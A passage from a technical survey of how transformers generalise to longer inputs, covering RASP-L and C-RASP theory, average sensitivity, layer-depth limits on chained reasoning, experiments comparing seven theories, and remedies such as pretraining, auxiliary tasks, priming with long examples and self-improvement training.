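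### Tasks with a short program

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, start from RASP, a programming language that other researchers designed in 2021 to match how a transformer computes. Each line of a RASP program either applies a function to every token separately, as a feed-forward network does, or lets every position gather values from other positions that meet some condition, as an attention head does. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

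Some RASP programs are possible for a transformer but very hard to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the language down to RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". Numbers must fit into eight bits, and a program can compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them. They conjecture that a causal (decoder-only) transformer will probably extend to longer inputs under three conditions:

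1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can express that solution.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

One line of RASP-L can check whether all the bits in a string are 1. At each position, the program searches the string so far for a 0, and outputs 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. It works the same way for strings of any length. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on 20-bit strings in which the last five bits were always 1, so the model could have learned to ignore them. In testing, they put the only 0 among those five bits, and the model was right every time. Searching the whole string is a simpler program than searching only the first 15 positions.

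The odd-or-even task (parity) has no such program. The natural method updates a running answer at every bit, which needs a loop. The alternative is to add up all the bits and check whether the sum is odd, but the sum grows with the length of the string, so training on short strings doesn't cover the larger sums. The table gives results for small transformers trained from scratch on all seven tasks in the main comparison.

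| Task | Short program | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count up from one number to another | Yes | Trained to length 60, nearly perfect at 150 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Perfect at 10 or more tokens past the training length |
| Copy a sequence without repeats | Yes | Trained to length 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Trained to length 35 or more, strong at 50 |
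| Copy a sequence of two repeating symbols | No | Fails |
| Add two numbers | No | At chance from 5 tokens past the training length |
| Odd or even number of 1s | No | At chance from 5 tokens past the training length |

In the copying task where every symbol is different, the model can search the input for the symbol it has just written and copy the one that follows it. In the task where symbols repeat, that search finds many matches, so the model has to work out exact positions instead.

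The third condition covers the shortcuts found in logic datasets. For example, Clark and colleagues' depth-0 model learned to call every unstated fact false, which is a very short program. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in the counting task, where models trained on sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

The conjecture is limited because failing to write a short program for a task is only weak evidence that none exists. Zhou and colleagues also cannot predict how far beyond its training lengths a model will generalise, and they suspect that finding the shortest program for a given training set is computationally intractable.

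### What counting can and cannot do

Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced a more restricted language in 2024, C-RASP or Counting RASP, whose limits are easier to prove. It has one way to move information between tokens, which Altabaa and colleagues write as

C(i) = #[j ≤ i : B(j)].

B is a yes-or-no property of a position, such as "this token is a 1". C(i) is the number of positions up to and including i that have property B. A program can add, subtract and compare counts, combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and use the outcome as the property in another count.

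The majority task is to decide whether at least half the bits are 1s. At the last position, the program checks whether the number of 1s is at least the number of 0s. An attention head that attends equally to every token so far gives the fractions of 1s and 0s instead of the counts, but comparing them gives the same answer because they have the same denominator. The difference between the fractions can shrink as the input grows, from about 0.01 with 51 ones in 101 bits to about 0.0001 with 5,001 ones in 10,001 bits, so rounding errors eventually make the comparison unreliable.

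Counting can also check whether brackets match. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for brackets nested at most four deep, and dropping one of its conditions removes the depth limit. The program also requires that, counting from the start, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, and that the two totals are equal at the end. The table shows the check for the string "( ) ) (".

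| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ( | ) | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Positions so far with too many closing brackets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but the last row is not zero, so the program rejects the string.

C-RASP cannot express parity, as strings made up entirely of 1s show. On these strings, the simplest properties have the same value at every position, so the number of positions up to i where one holds is either always 0 or always i. Such counts are straight lines, and two straight lines cross at most once, so the result of comparing them stops changing after some position. The number of positions where the comparison is true then follows a straight line from there on, so comparisons at the next level also eventually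 stop changing. A program has a fixed number of levels, so all its values eventually stop changing, but parity changes with every additional 1.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised training procedure is guaranteed to find a solution that extends to longer inputs. The guarantee covers transformers with no positional encoding. It also covers those with absolute encodings, for a version of C-RASP that can refer to positions.

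### When one bit changes the answer

A program can exist without training ever finding it. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin (2024) proposed a measure of how hard a task is to learn, called average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function f of n bits, it is the average, over all strings x, of the number of positions i for which

f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped).

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity on n bits is n. Flipping a bit changes the majority only when the other bits are tied or nearly tied. For odd n, the average sensitivity of majority is roughly √(2n/π), which is about 8 for 101 bits and 25 for 1,001 bits.

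Hahn and Rofin showed that if a function is very sensitive to its input, any transformer that computes it is also very sensitive to its weights. The good weight settings are then isolated points, and almost any small change to them raises the error sharply. Training moves the weights in small steps towards lower error, so it is unlikely to find one. They predict that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length n.

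Altabaa and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained a four-layer transformer to tell whether eight-bit strings had an odd or even number of 1s. There are only 256 such strings, so the network could have memorised them all. With 65,536 training examples, its accuracy on the training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five random starts.

Average sensitivity applies only to strings of random bits, so it gives no prediction for a set of clauses or rules.

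### What a fixed number of layers allows

Reasoning depth has a different limit, the number of layers. The hand-built BERT for SimpleLogic applies one step of forward chaining per layer, so 12 layers are enough for proofs of 10 steps. When every rule has a single condition, a network can cover more than one step per layer, because the task is then to check whether a path in a graph leads from a known fact to the conclusion.

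*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) proves that, when links run in both directions, a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this problem for paths of up to 3^L links, but no longer. If each node's vector lists the nodes within distance d, the attention score between two nodes can show whether their lists overlap, which means the nodes are at most 2d apart. If the lists overlap, the first node can add the second node's list to its own, which extends its reach to 3d. Each layer therefore triples the distance. Two layers reach 9 links, and twelve would reach more than 500,000.

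With any method, a fixed number of layers can follow chains only up to a fixed length. Rules with several conditions are even harder, because no known general shortcut combines steps the way the graph method does.

The limit also applies to 2-SAT, which an ordinary algorithm solves quickly. The clause "A or B" amounts to two rules, "if not A then B" and "if not B then A". A 2-SAT problem is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable, chains of these rules lead from the variable to its negation and back. The ordinary algorithm is fast because it can follow a long chain one link at a time, but a network that answers in one pass has to cover the chain within its layers.

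Twelve layers should be plenty for the chains in most logic tests, if training found the tripling method. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training finds anything similar. The paper first gave a transformer random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 links and asked whether two nodes were connected. The model reached more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps, but mostly by using the shortcut that nodes with many links are more likely to be connected.

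They then designed a task with no such shortcut. Half the graphs are two separate rings of n nodes each, and half are one ring of 2n nodes. The model has to determine whether two marked nodes are connected. In the single ring, they are always n links apart. Every node has two links in both kinds of graph, and any set of n − 1 links looks the same in both, so the model has to combine at least n links to get any evidence about the answer.

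The number of training steps needed rose roughly exponentially with n. A model with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for n = 7 within 100,000 steps (about 51 million graphs). Two layers of the simplified transformer can in theory handle a seven-link path, so the difficulty was in learning to do it.

Abbe and colleagues define the globality of a task as the smallest number of tokens that gives any usable evidence about the label beyond how often each token occurs. They conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat chance only if this number stays constant as inputs grow, and they prove that training fails on a variant of the ring task. Larger rule problems do not always have high globality, because surface statistics such as the rule count give some evidence about the label.

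### Seven theories on the same tasks

These theories make conflicting predictions about several simple tasks. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues tested seven of the theories on the same problems. The table describes each theory and gives its prediction for three tasks. In the lookup task, the model must find the previous occurrence of the current symbol and report the symbol that followed it. The last column shows for how many tasks the theory correctly predicted whether small transformers would generalise to longer inputs.

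| Theory | How it models a transformer | Majority | Parity | One lookup | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each head reads one earlier token | Hard | Hard | Easy | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Each head reads one token on either side | Hard | Hard | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | Heads can average over many tokens | Easy | Easy | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| C-RASP | Heads only count earlier tokens | Easy | Hard | Hard | 13 of 16 |
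| MPC | Machines exchange short messages and compute freely | Easy | Easy | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | Little information passes from the start of the input to the end | Hard | Easy | Easy | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if single bits often change the answer | Easy | Hard | None | 5 of 6 |
| Result | | Extends | Fails | Extends | |

C-RASP made the most accurate predictions among the theories that cover all 16 tasks. The other theories' scores are less impressive than they look, because small transformers failed to generalise to longer inputs on 10 of the 16 tasks, so predicting failure on every task would also have scored 10.

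The models trained on problems of five sizes between n = 8 and n = 32, with 8,192 examples in total, and Altabaa and colleagues tested them up to n = 256. They crossed three network sizes, from two to eight layers, with nine positional encodings, and trained each of the 27 combinations from five random starts. Since chance level differs between tasks, they rescaled accuracy as

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

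and counted a task as solved if a single trained model scored at least 90% on this scale at every size up to 256. For an evenly balanced yes-or-no task, this means 95% ordinary accuracy. The standard is strict about accuracy but generous about reliability, because one success in 135 runs is enough.

Majority and checking whether all bits are 1 both extended to 256 bits. Bracket matching with unlimited nesting also extended, but in only one of the 135 runs, which used a network with no positional encoding. C-RASP solves this task with two counts, but training does not reliably find that solution.

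The lookup task extended in 5 of the 27 combinations, although it is hard by the C-RASP criterion. A C-RASP program can only average earlier tokens with equal weight, so it cannot direct attention to a particular symbol. With a fixed vocabulary, it can instead keep a separate count for each possible symbol, but Altabaa and colleagues prove that the program can then be exponentially larger than the single attention head that performs the same computation.

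Chaining lookups was much harder. In a separate experiment with training and testing at the same size, the network managed two lookups in a row only at n = 8 and never managed three. Rule chaining consists largely of such lookups, because each step must find a rule whose condition matches the last conclusion. The networks also failed to decide whether a path connects two nodes in graphs of only eight nodes.

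Some of the failures come from the training signal. One network failed to learn whether a particular link appeared in a list when it was trained only on the final answer. It learned the task when the training data also marked each link as matching or not and put the question before the list, and one combination extended to length 256. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the theories are much more reliable when they call a task hard than when they call it easy, because proving that a solution exists gives little evidence that training will find it. Even a correct prediction that a task is hard can rest on the wrong reason. Star-free and C-RASP rule out parity on the grounds that no suitable program exists, while the experiment suggests that the failure is in training.

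No single positional encoding worked best on every task. Networks with sine-and-cosine encodings generalised to longer inputs when reporting the symbol at a given position, and those with relative encodings did so on the lookup task. Only networks without a positional encoding did so on unlimited bracket matching. Causal and bidirectional networks performed similarly on most tasks, which matters for BERT and T5's encoder because they are bidirectional and much of the theory concerns causal networks.

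Altabaa and colleagues also gave a similar set of tasks to five pretrained models, ranging from GPT-4o mini (July 2024) to GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), with three worked examples and reasoning switched off. At n = 128, the models reliably solved only the simplest tasks, such as checking whether all the bits are 1 or whether a given link appears in a list. They failed at majority, which far smaller networks had learned, but succeeded at the link task, which those networks had not learned from final answers alone. Pretraining therefore changes which tasks a model can do in one pass, so a theory of the architecture alone cannot predict which ones it will solve.

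When Altabaa and colleagues let GPT-5 write out its reasoning, it solved most of the tasks up to n = 128, including parity and path-finding. The main exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three given positions are all 1. On addition, 3% to 25% of its answers, depending on the format, ran out of space and were counted as wrong.

### Longer plans and more objects

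Theories based on C-RASP assume a fixed vocabulary, but larger logic problems usually have more names as well as more text. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats these two kinds of growth separately. The task is to decide whether a plan, given as a list of actions, leads from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan fails if any action's preconditions do not hold or if it does not reach the goal.

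Whether the task extends to any length depends on how the actions change the state. In a domain called Colors, actions add a coloured ball to a bag or remove all balls of one colour. Under rules that Sarrof and colleagues call well-formed, every action must change which colours are in the bag, so an action can add red only when the bag has none and remove it only when the bag has some. Additions and removals of red then alternate, and counting them is enough to tell whether red is in the bag. It is there if it was added once more than it was removed, counting a ball that starts in the bag as an addition. Looser rules allow redundant actions, so the same counts can occur whether or not red is in the bag.

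| Actions on an empty bag | Added | Removed | Red in the bag at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add red, remove red, add red | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Add red, add red, remove red | 2 | 1 | No |

The model now has to find the last action that affected red. This is a version of the "flip-flop" problem. Xinting Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that C-RASP cannot solve it, even with information about positions, and the same proof covers parity. Parity appears in plans when the effect of an action depends on the current state. In the game Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours, so a light's state depends on whether the number of presses that affect it is odd or even.

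Sarrof and colleagues extended the language to C*-RASP to handle new objects. C*-RASP splits the vocabulary into a fixed set of words, such as the names of actions, and a growing set of object names. A program can test whether a token is a particular action, but it can only compare object names with each other. To check that a robot may pick up ball 7 in room 3, for example, it counts earlier statements that place a ball in a room and contain the same two names. Because this check only compares names, it also works for ball 700.

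They prove that C*-RASP can check plans in two kinds of domain, well-formed ones and ones where actions only add facts. Under more general rules, it cannot check plans in some domains. A plan whose actions only add facts closely resembles a written forward-chaining proof, since each action, like a rule, requires certain facts and yields new ones. The theorem therefore suggests that a transformer could learn to check such proofs at any length, even though the number of layers limits its ability to find one in a single pass.

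Sarrof and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200 actions. They then increased the number of objects with the plan length held at 100, testing 90 to 130 objects in a robot domain and 13 to 15 in Colors. Separately, they lengthened the plans with the number of objects held constant. In the well-formed domains, the networks generalised both to more objects and to longer plans. In the looser version of Colors, accuracy fell as plans got longer and as objects were added. In the robot domain with only added facts, accuracy stayed high but declined slightly. The robot domain gives better evidence about new objects because the range tested in Colors is narrow.

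In Lights Out, accuracy was at chance on longer plans even though the grid always had 25 lights. Sarrof and colleagues rewrote the game with a separate action for every combination of the states of a light and its neighbours. This raises the number of actions from 25 to 512, but each action's name now specifies what it changes, so the network can keep track by counting. With this version, the network generalised perfectly to longer plans. The game itself had not changed, so the improvement came from spelling out more of the state in the text.

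A network cannot compare object names whose vectors were never trained, so the theory assumes that short training problems draw names from the whole range, for example by shifting all the object numbers by a random amount.

### How long the training inputs must be

The guarantee behind C-RASP and C*-RASP concerns an idealised learner. For a target length n, the learner considers only networks of limited numerical precision whose attention depends on the distance between tokens, not their absolute positions. Among these, it picks the simplest one that gives the right answer on every possible input of length n/2. As n grows, the short inputs rule out more wrong algorithms. There are only finitely many candidates, so from some length on, the learner picks a network that is right up to length n.

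Real training, by contrast, uses only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are already about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and it does not search for the simplest network. The guarantee also does not cover rotary encodings or models that start from pretrained weights. Most importantly, it establishes that a sufficient training length exists but not what that length is.

Yang and colleagues prove that for C-RASP in general, no formula or algorithm can supply it. Their proof, which already holds for programs with two levels of counting, goes as follows:

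1. Suppose an algorithm could take the size of a program and return a length N, such that any two different programs of that size disagree on some string no longer than N.
2. One could then find out whether a program accepts any string at all. It would be enough to compare it, on every string up to length N, with a program that rejects everything.
3. C-RASP programs can express equations between whole numbers, with the number of x's in a string standing for the value of x. To express x × y = z, for example, a program can require one block of z's for every y, with as many z's in each block as there are x's.
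4. Such a program accepts a string exactly when the equations have a solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.
5. The algorithm in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

Two-layer networks can carry out these programs, so the same result applies to them, provided that attention itself does not round its numbers.

Real computers round numbers, and the results under that assumption are slightly better. A network that rounds every number to a fixed precision, including inside attention, can count only up to some limit. Yang and colleagues prove that a sufficient training length then exists and is at most exponential in the size and precision of the network. They also show that some tasks need an exponential training length. For example, a one-layer network with p bits of precision can check whether a string has at least 2^p copies of a letter. With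 16 bits, the threshold is 65,536 copies, and on every string shorter than that, the network gives the same answer as one that always answers "no".

These are worst-case results, and particular tasks can be much easier. Chen and colleagues (2025) earlier gave computable bounds for programs with a single level of counting. For the majority task, the required length grows only with the square of the largest constant in the program. Izzo, Nichani and Lee also found finite bounds for one- and two-layer transformers with smoother internal functions. Yang and colleagues argue that such networks probably cannot carry out every C-RASP program, so the two results do not conflict.

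The negative result holds even for a learner trained perfectly on all strings up to the chosen length. Yang and colleagues offer it as one reason experiments find only partial success. Transformers have generalised from 50 tokens to 150, and in other studies from 40 to 500, but accuracy always fell at some greater length. A test at a few multiples of the training length therefore cannot show whether a network has learned the general rule or will start making errors at slightly greater lengths.

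## What pretraining, related tasks and a few long examples add

The C-RASP guarantees do not cover models that start from pretrained weights, as nearly all the satisfiability and rule classifiers do. Pretraining could help these classifiers with larger problems because it exposes them to long texts, so fewer positions are new, and it may teach operations that a logic task can reuse, such as finding an earlier mention of a word. In 2022 Anil and colleagues tested whether pretraining is enough for a fine-tuned model to generalise to longer problems, and whether bigger models generalise further.

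### Bigger models, the same drop

"Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models" tests fine-tuned versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, at four sizes from 244 million to 64 billion weights. One task was parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, with 10 to 21 bits in training and up to 40 in testing. The other was finding the final value of a variable in a short program. For example, a program might set k to True and l to False, replace k with "k and l", and then replace k with "not k", which leaves k as True. Training programs had 3 to 8 operations and test programs had up to 19, and nearly every operation affected the answer.

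All four models were perfect or nearly perfect at the training lengths. Accuracy fell quickly at longer lengths, and the largest model did about as badly as the smallest. For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained a 422-million-parameter model on programs with their lines in random order. Such a model cannot follow the computation and can only use correlations that survive shuffling, yet on long programs it did as well as the models trained on programs in their original order.

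They then varied the number of steps while keeping the number of tokens fixed. Every bit string had 30 bits, with 10 to 20 ones in training and 1 to 30 in testing, so no test string contained an unfamiliar position. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and at chance outside it. Outside the range, the models mostly gave one answer for strings with many ones and the other for strings with few, so their accuracy alternated between nearly 100% and nearly 0% from one count to the next. Anil and colleagues infer that the models had learned to count the ones and look up an answer for each count, a method that doesn't extend to counts outside the training range.

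The number of operations also mattered less than reasoning depth. A model with 255 million weights, trained on varied programs of up to 16 lines, handled longer programs well when their longest chain of dependent operations was no longer than in training. This is consistent with the network resolving a few links of the chain in each layer, and suggests that longer text did little harm by itself.

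Two further observations weaken the case for pretraining in direct prediction. In early trials, training from random weights often gave similar accuracy to fine-tuning a pretrained model, at both the training lengths and longer ones. Models with the same error at the training lengths could also differ widely on longer strings, depending on settings such as the learning rate. Choosing settings by accuracy at the training lengths, as is usual, can therefore lead to poor accuracy on longer strings.

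### Worked examples in the prompt

Anil and colleagues combined fine-tuning with two other techniques: putting a few solved problems in the prompt and having the model write a reasoning trace. The table summarises the results.

| Method | Training lengths | Longer problems | Better in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Poor | Poor | No |
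| Fine-tuning with solved examples | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Fine-tuning with traces | Nearly perfect | Poor | No |
| Solved examples with traces, no fine-tuning | Fair | Fair | Yes |
| All three | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect on some tasks | Yes |

The fifth row is for parity rewritten as a story about a coin that some people flip and others leave alone. The prompt contained a few short stories, each with a trace of the coin's state after every person. With this prompt, the 128-billion-weight LaMDA could write traces of up to 20 steps much more accurately than guessing. It could already follow a template, so the examples only had to show which one to use.

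Compared with no fine-tuning, fine-tuning on traces without examples in the prompt raised accuracy on short coin stories but lowered it on longer ones. Adding solved examples to every fine-tuning problem prevented this drop. The same method did not help with the programs or with a more artificial wording of the coin task, both of which the pretrained model already handled badly. Anil and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with solved examples extends a skill the model already has, and that a skill it has to learn during fine-tuning stays limited to the training lengths.

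They also investigated why fine-tuning on traces fails. They first suspected positions, so they padded all strings and traces with dummy symbols to keep the token count constant and the bit needed at each step at the same distance. This helped, but accuracy still dropped on longer strings. They then hid the tokens that a correct step does not need. In parity, a step needs only the next bit and the last running answer. With everything else hidden, the models generalised perfectly to longer strings. Irrelevant input bits had reduced accuracy more than irrelevant parts of the trace. Fine-tuning had taught the models to carry out each step, but not to find its inputs reliably among many similar tokens.

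Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later addressed this weakness through the training data. In *The Imitation Game*, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on traces in which each step first copies out the values it will use. On the longest problems in an enumeration task, far beyond its training lengths, the model scored 92.6%, compared with 63.6% without the copying.

### What pretraining changes and what it leaves alone

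Anil and colleagues' two tasks are hard for any transformer that answers immediately, so they may be a harsh test of pretraining. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) uses ten tasks that theory divides into easy and hard. The model either copies a string forwards or backwards, or finds a given symbol and reports its left or right neighbour. Six tasks have a program in the version of C-RASP that can refer to positions. The other four do not, because a symbol can occur several times and the model must use its last occurrence or copy the repeats in order.

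Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position, so they shifted the positions of every training input by a random amount, which trained all the vectors that longer inputs would use. They counted only runs that had learned their training data completely. Accuracy stayed perfect on the six tasks with a program and fell on the four without one. Because the model had trained on all the positions, unfamiliar positions cannot explain the four failures. The experiment covers only one model of modest size, and they leave open whether the limits matter for models trained on far longer texts.

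Pretraining changed how well models did before any fine-tuning. Given only solved examples, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 were better at reporting the symbol after a given one than the symbol before it, although theory treats the two tasks as equally hard. They also copied strings with repeated symbols, one of the hard tasks, almost perfectly up to 50 tokens. When they copied meaningless paragraphs of about 500 tokens, they made errors, nearly always just after a token that was followed by different tokens in different places. A skill from pretraining can therefore look complete at moderate lengths and still have the limit that the theory predicts.

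*Extrapolation by Association* gives the most direct evidence that pretraining helps. It fine-tuned SmolLM, the 360-million-weight model from which Gelberg and colleagues removed the positional encoding, on adding numbers written with the last digit first and on finding the shortest path through a maze. Fine-tuning started from checkpoints saved between steps 160,000 and 2.56 million of pretraining, and the later the checkpoint, the further the model generalised on both tasks. Prior exposure to the tasks does not explain this, because the model got almost no additions right without fine-tuning and the symbols for the maze's nodes were new to it.

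Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues found the opposite trend in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (October 2026). They trained language models with 400 million weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on texts of 4,000 to 8,000. The models did best on the long texts early in training, after 12,000 to 28,000 steps, and then got worse. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights during training, made the decline much faster. Without it, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, but performance still fell to almost half the peak by the end. The models were overfitting to the length of their training texts. Dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero during training, largely prevented this. After brief further training with dropout, and with most of its attention limited to nearby tokens, a 3-billion-weight model found hidden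 items in texts 64 times as long as its training texts.

The two results concern different lengths. The additions and mazes were longer than the fine-tuning examples but probably much shorter than the texts SmolLM was pretrained on, while Vasylenko and colleagues tested inputs longer than the pretraining texts. More pretraining may therefore help a classifier whose larger problems stay within the pretraining length and hurt one whose problems exceed it, as a 50-variable problem does for T5, though neither study tested logic problems.

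### Longer practice on a related task

Pretraining text has little obvious connection with addition. In its main experiments, *Extrapolation by Association* deliberately uses more closely related tasks. It trains small six-layer transformers from scratch on two or three tasks at once, with the main task only at short lengths and the auxiliary tasks at up to twice those lengths.

| Main task | Longest in training | Auxiliary tasks | Longest in training |
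|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | Addition without carrying; marking where carries occur | 32 digits |
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | Subtraction | 32 digits |
| Reversing a string and switching its capitals | 16 characters | Reversing; switching capitals | 32 characters |
| Tracing a search through a maze | 32 nodes | Finding the shortest path | 64 nodes |

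A model trained on addition alone failed beyond 16 digits. When a model also trained on a longer auxiliary task, with sums still limited to 16 digits, it often did about as well on 32-digit sums as on the auxiliary task at that length. Training on either maze task improved results on the other. All the mazes lay on the same 8-by-8 grid, so mazes with more nodes had no new node names that could affect the comparison.

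Control experiments tested whether an auxiliary task helps simply by exposing the model to later positions. In one, the auxiliary task had exactly the format of long addition, but the answer was just a copy of the first number. In another, the model practised reversing long strings while learning to copy short ones. Neither helped the main task, so exposure to long inputs was not enough on its own. When an auxiliary task did help, the main task probably reused part of its computation. Experiments that turned off attention heads one at a time support this. At points in training where addition generalised better to longer inputs, it depended on more of the same heads as its auxiliary task. The unrelated pairs showed no such relation.

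The effect is fragile. In each experiment, only some of the five random starts generalised to longer inputs, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated during training while accuracy on short sums stayed steady. Transfer worked best when the auxiliary task's longest input was between half and twice as long as the main task's. It was weaker when the model practised one auxiliary task instead of two, especially if that task was marking carries rather than adding digits. SmolLM showed the same pattern as the small models, though it could already copy strings well beyond its fine-tuning lengths without an auxiliary task.

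A comparable experiment on logic problems might train a classifier on satisfiability with up to 12 variables and on unit propagation with up to 24. Both tasks require finding a clause that mentions a given variable, but satisfiability also requires combining many clauses, so it is hard to say how much the larger unit propagation problems would help the model with satisfiability beyond 12 variables.

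### A handful of long examples

The most direct remedy is to put a few long problems into the training set. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this priming in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*. They trained transformers that read in both directions, like BERT, but started from random weights. After training on addition of numbers with up to five digits, models with relative position encodings scored up to 98.3% on 15-digit sums, while models with absolute encodings failed at six digits. Whatever their encoding, models learned to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers almost perfectly, but none could multiply a six-digit number by a three-digit one.

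Further training on 35-digit numbers fixed this at a price. It took 1,000 long numbers, and afterwards the model could no longer multiply the five-digit ones. Priming avoided both problems. With 50 long numbers mixed into a training set of 5,000, accuracy was close to 100% at both lengths. With fewer than 25, the model did not learn the long problems at all. The number of long examples needed grew slowly with the size of the training set and in a straight line with the target length:

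| Short training set | Long examples needed for 35 digits |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 100 |

For six-digit numbers, 10 examples were enough.

These counts understate the data used for priming because they include only the long numbers. The training procedure multiplied each long number by a new three-digit factor every time it was used. With 50 long numbers and 1,500 passes, the model trained on about 75,000 multiplications, tens of thousands of them different. A satisfiability problem has no second part that a program can redraw so freely, so matching the 50 long numbers might take many more than 50 problems.

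Priming on 35-digit numbers taught the model to multiply at that length but at no other new length. When Jelassi and colleagues primed with even lengths only, the model learned those and failed on the odd lengths between them. To cover every length from 6 to 35, they needed examples at each one, 500 in all, which gave over 95% accuracy throughout. New positions can't have been the only difficulty, because a model that could otherwise multiply would not fail at 33 digits after succeeding at 32 and 34. They were also less of an obstacle here because the training format filled short numbers up to the full length with a padding symbol, so the model had always read inputs of that size.

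### How long and how many

If long examples are worth so much, how should someone with a fixed training budget divide it between number and length? Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give an answer for networks that round every number to a fixed precision and have no positional encoding. Such a network behaves like a machine with a limited number of states that never returns to a state it has left. The argument compares the trained network with one that computes the right answers:

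1. The two networks together also form a machine of this kind, with one extra state that means "the answers have differed".
2. Let C be an upper limit on the number of state changes the machine can make. If a long string can reach the extra state, then a string of at most C tokens can reach it too, since tokens that cause no change can be left out.
3. Two networks that agree on every string of up to C tokens therefore agree on all strings.
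4. In a random string over s symbols, each token moves an unfinished machine forward with probability at least 1/s. The chance that a string of K tokens takes the machine all the way to its last state is therefore at least a(K), the probability of C or more successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s.
5. A training string that does not get this far may contain no evidence about long inputs. With N random training strings of up to K tokens, the error on longer inputs is, with high probability, at most

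error ≤ s/(s − 1) × B / (N × a(K)),

where B depends on the sizes of the two networks and on how certain the bound has to be.

For two symbols and C = 10, the formula gives the following trade-off. The last two rows use a common scale on which one very long string counts as 1.

| Longest training string, K | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a(K) | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
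| Strings needed | 1,024 | 52 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Total tokens needed | 10,240 | 622 | 99 | 34 | 28 | 40 |

Doubling the length from 10 to 20 tokens cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond 25 tokens, extra length doesn't help. Below 10, a(K) is zero and no number of strings gives a guarantee.

Henry and colleagues checked the pattern by training ordinary transformers on three families of tasks and testing them on strings five times as long as the training strings. One task asks whether a string contains all 15 letters of an alphabet. About three in a million random 15-letter strings do, so a large set of them has almost no positive cases. A random string needs about 50 letters on average to include all 15. As the bound predicts, the models needed far fewer training strings when those strings were longer, and more complicated tasks needed longer strings and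 more of them.

The formula cannot determine how many variables the training problems should have, because its constants are enormous at the precision of real networks and it assumes a learner that tries random weights until some fit the data. The networks it covers cannot compute even the majority of a string of bits, and random logic problems are more complicated than random strings. The reason for the trade-off should still apply, because large problems can contain long chains of clauses that do not fit in small ones, and a classifier cannot learn from small problems how to treat those chains.

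### Training on the model's own answers

Long examples need correct labels, which are hard to obtain for some tasks. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) use the model's own answers as labels in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They train the model on correct short examples, have it answer problems one step longer, add those answers to the training set as if they were correct, continue training, and repeat. The method relies on many models generalising slightly beyond their training length, such as answering most 17-digit additions correctly after training on 16 digits.

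Lee and colleagues trained a transformer with 14 million weights on additions of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. In each later round, they added 50,000 of the model's own answers to the training data, one digit longer than before, until it reached nearly perfect accuracy at 100 digits. The same method extended copying and reversing strings from 10 characters to more than 120. After each round, the model was also over 99% accurate at more lengths beyond its training data, so the length could be increased by several steps at a time. However, they chose the number of steps using the true test accuracy, which nobody would have in practice.

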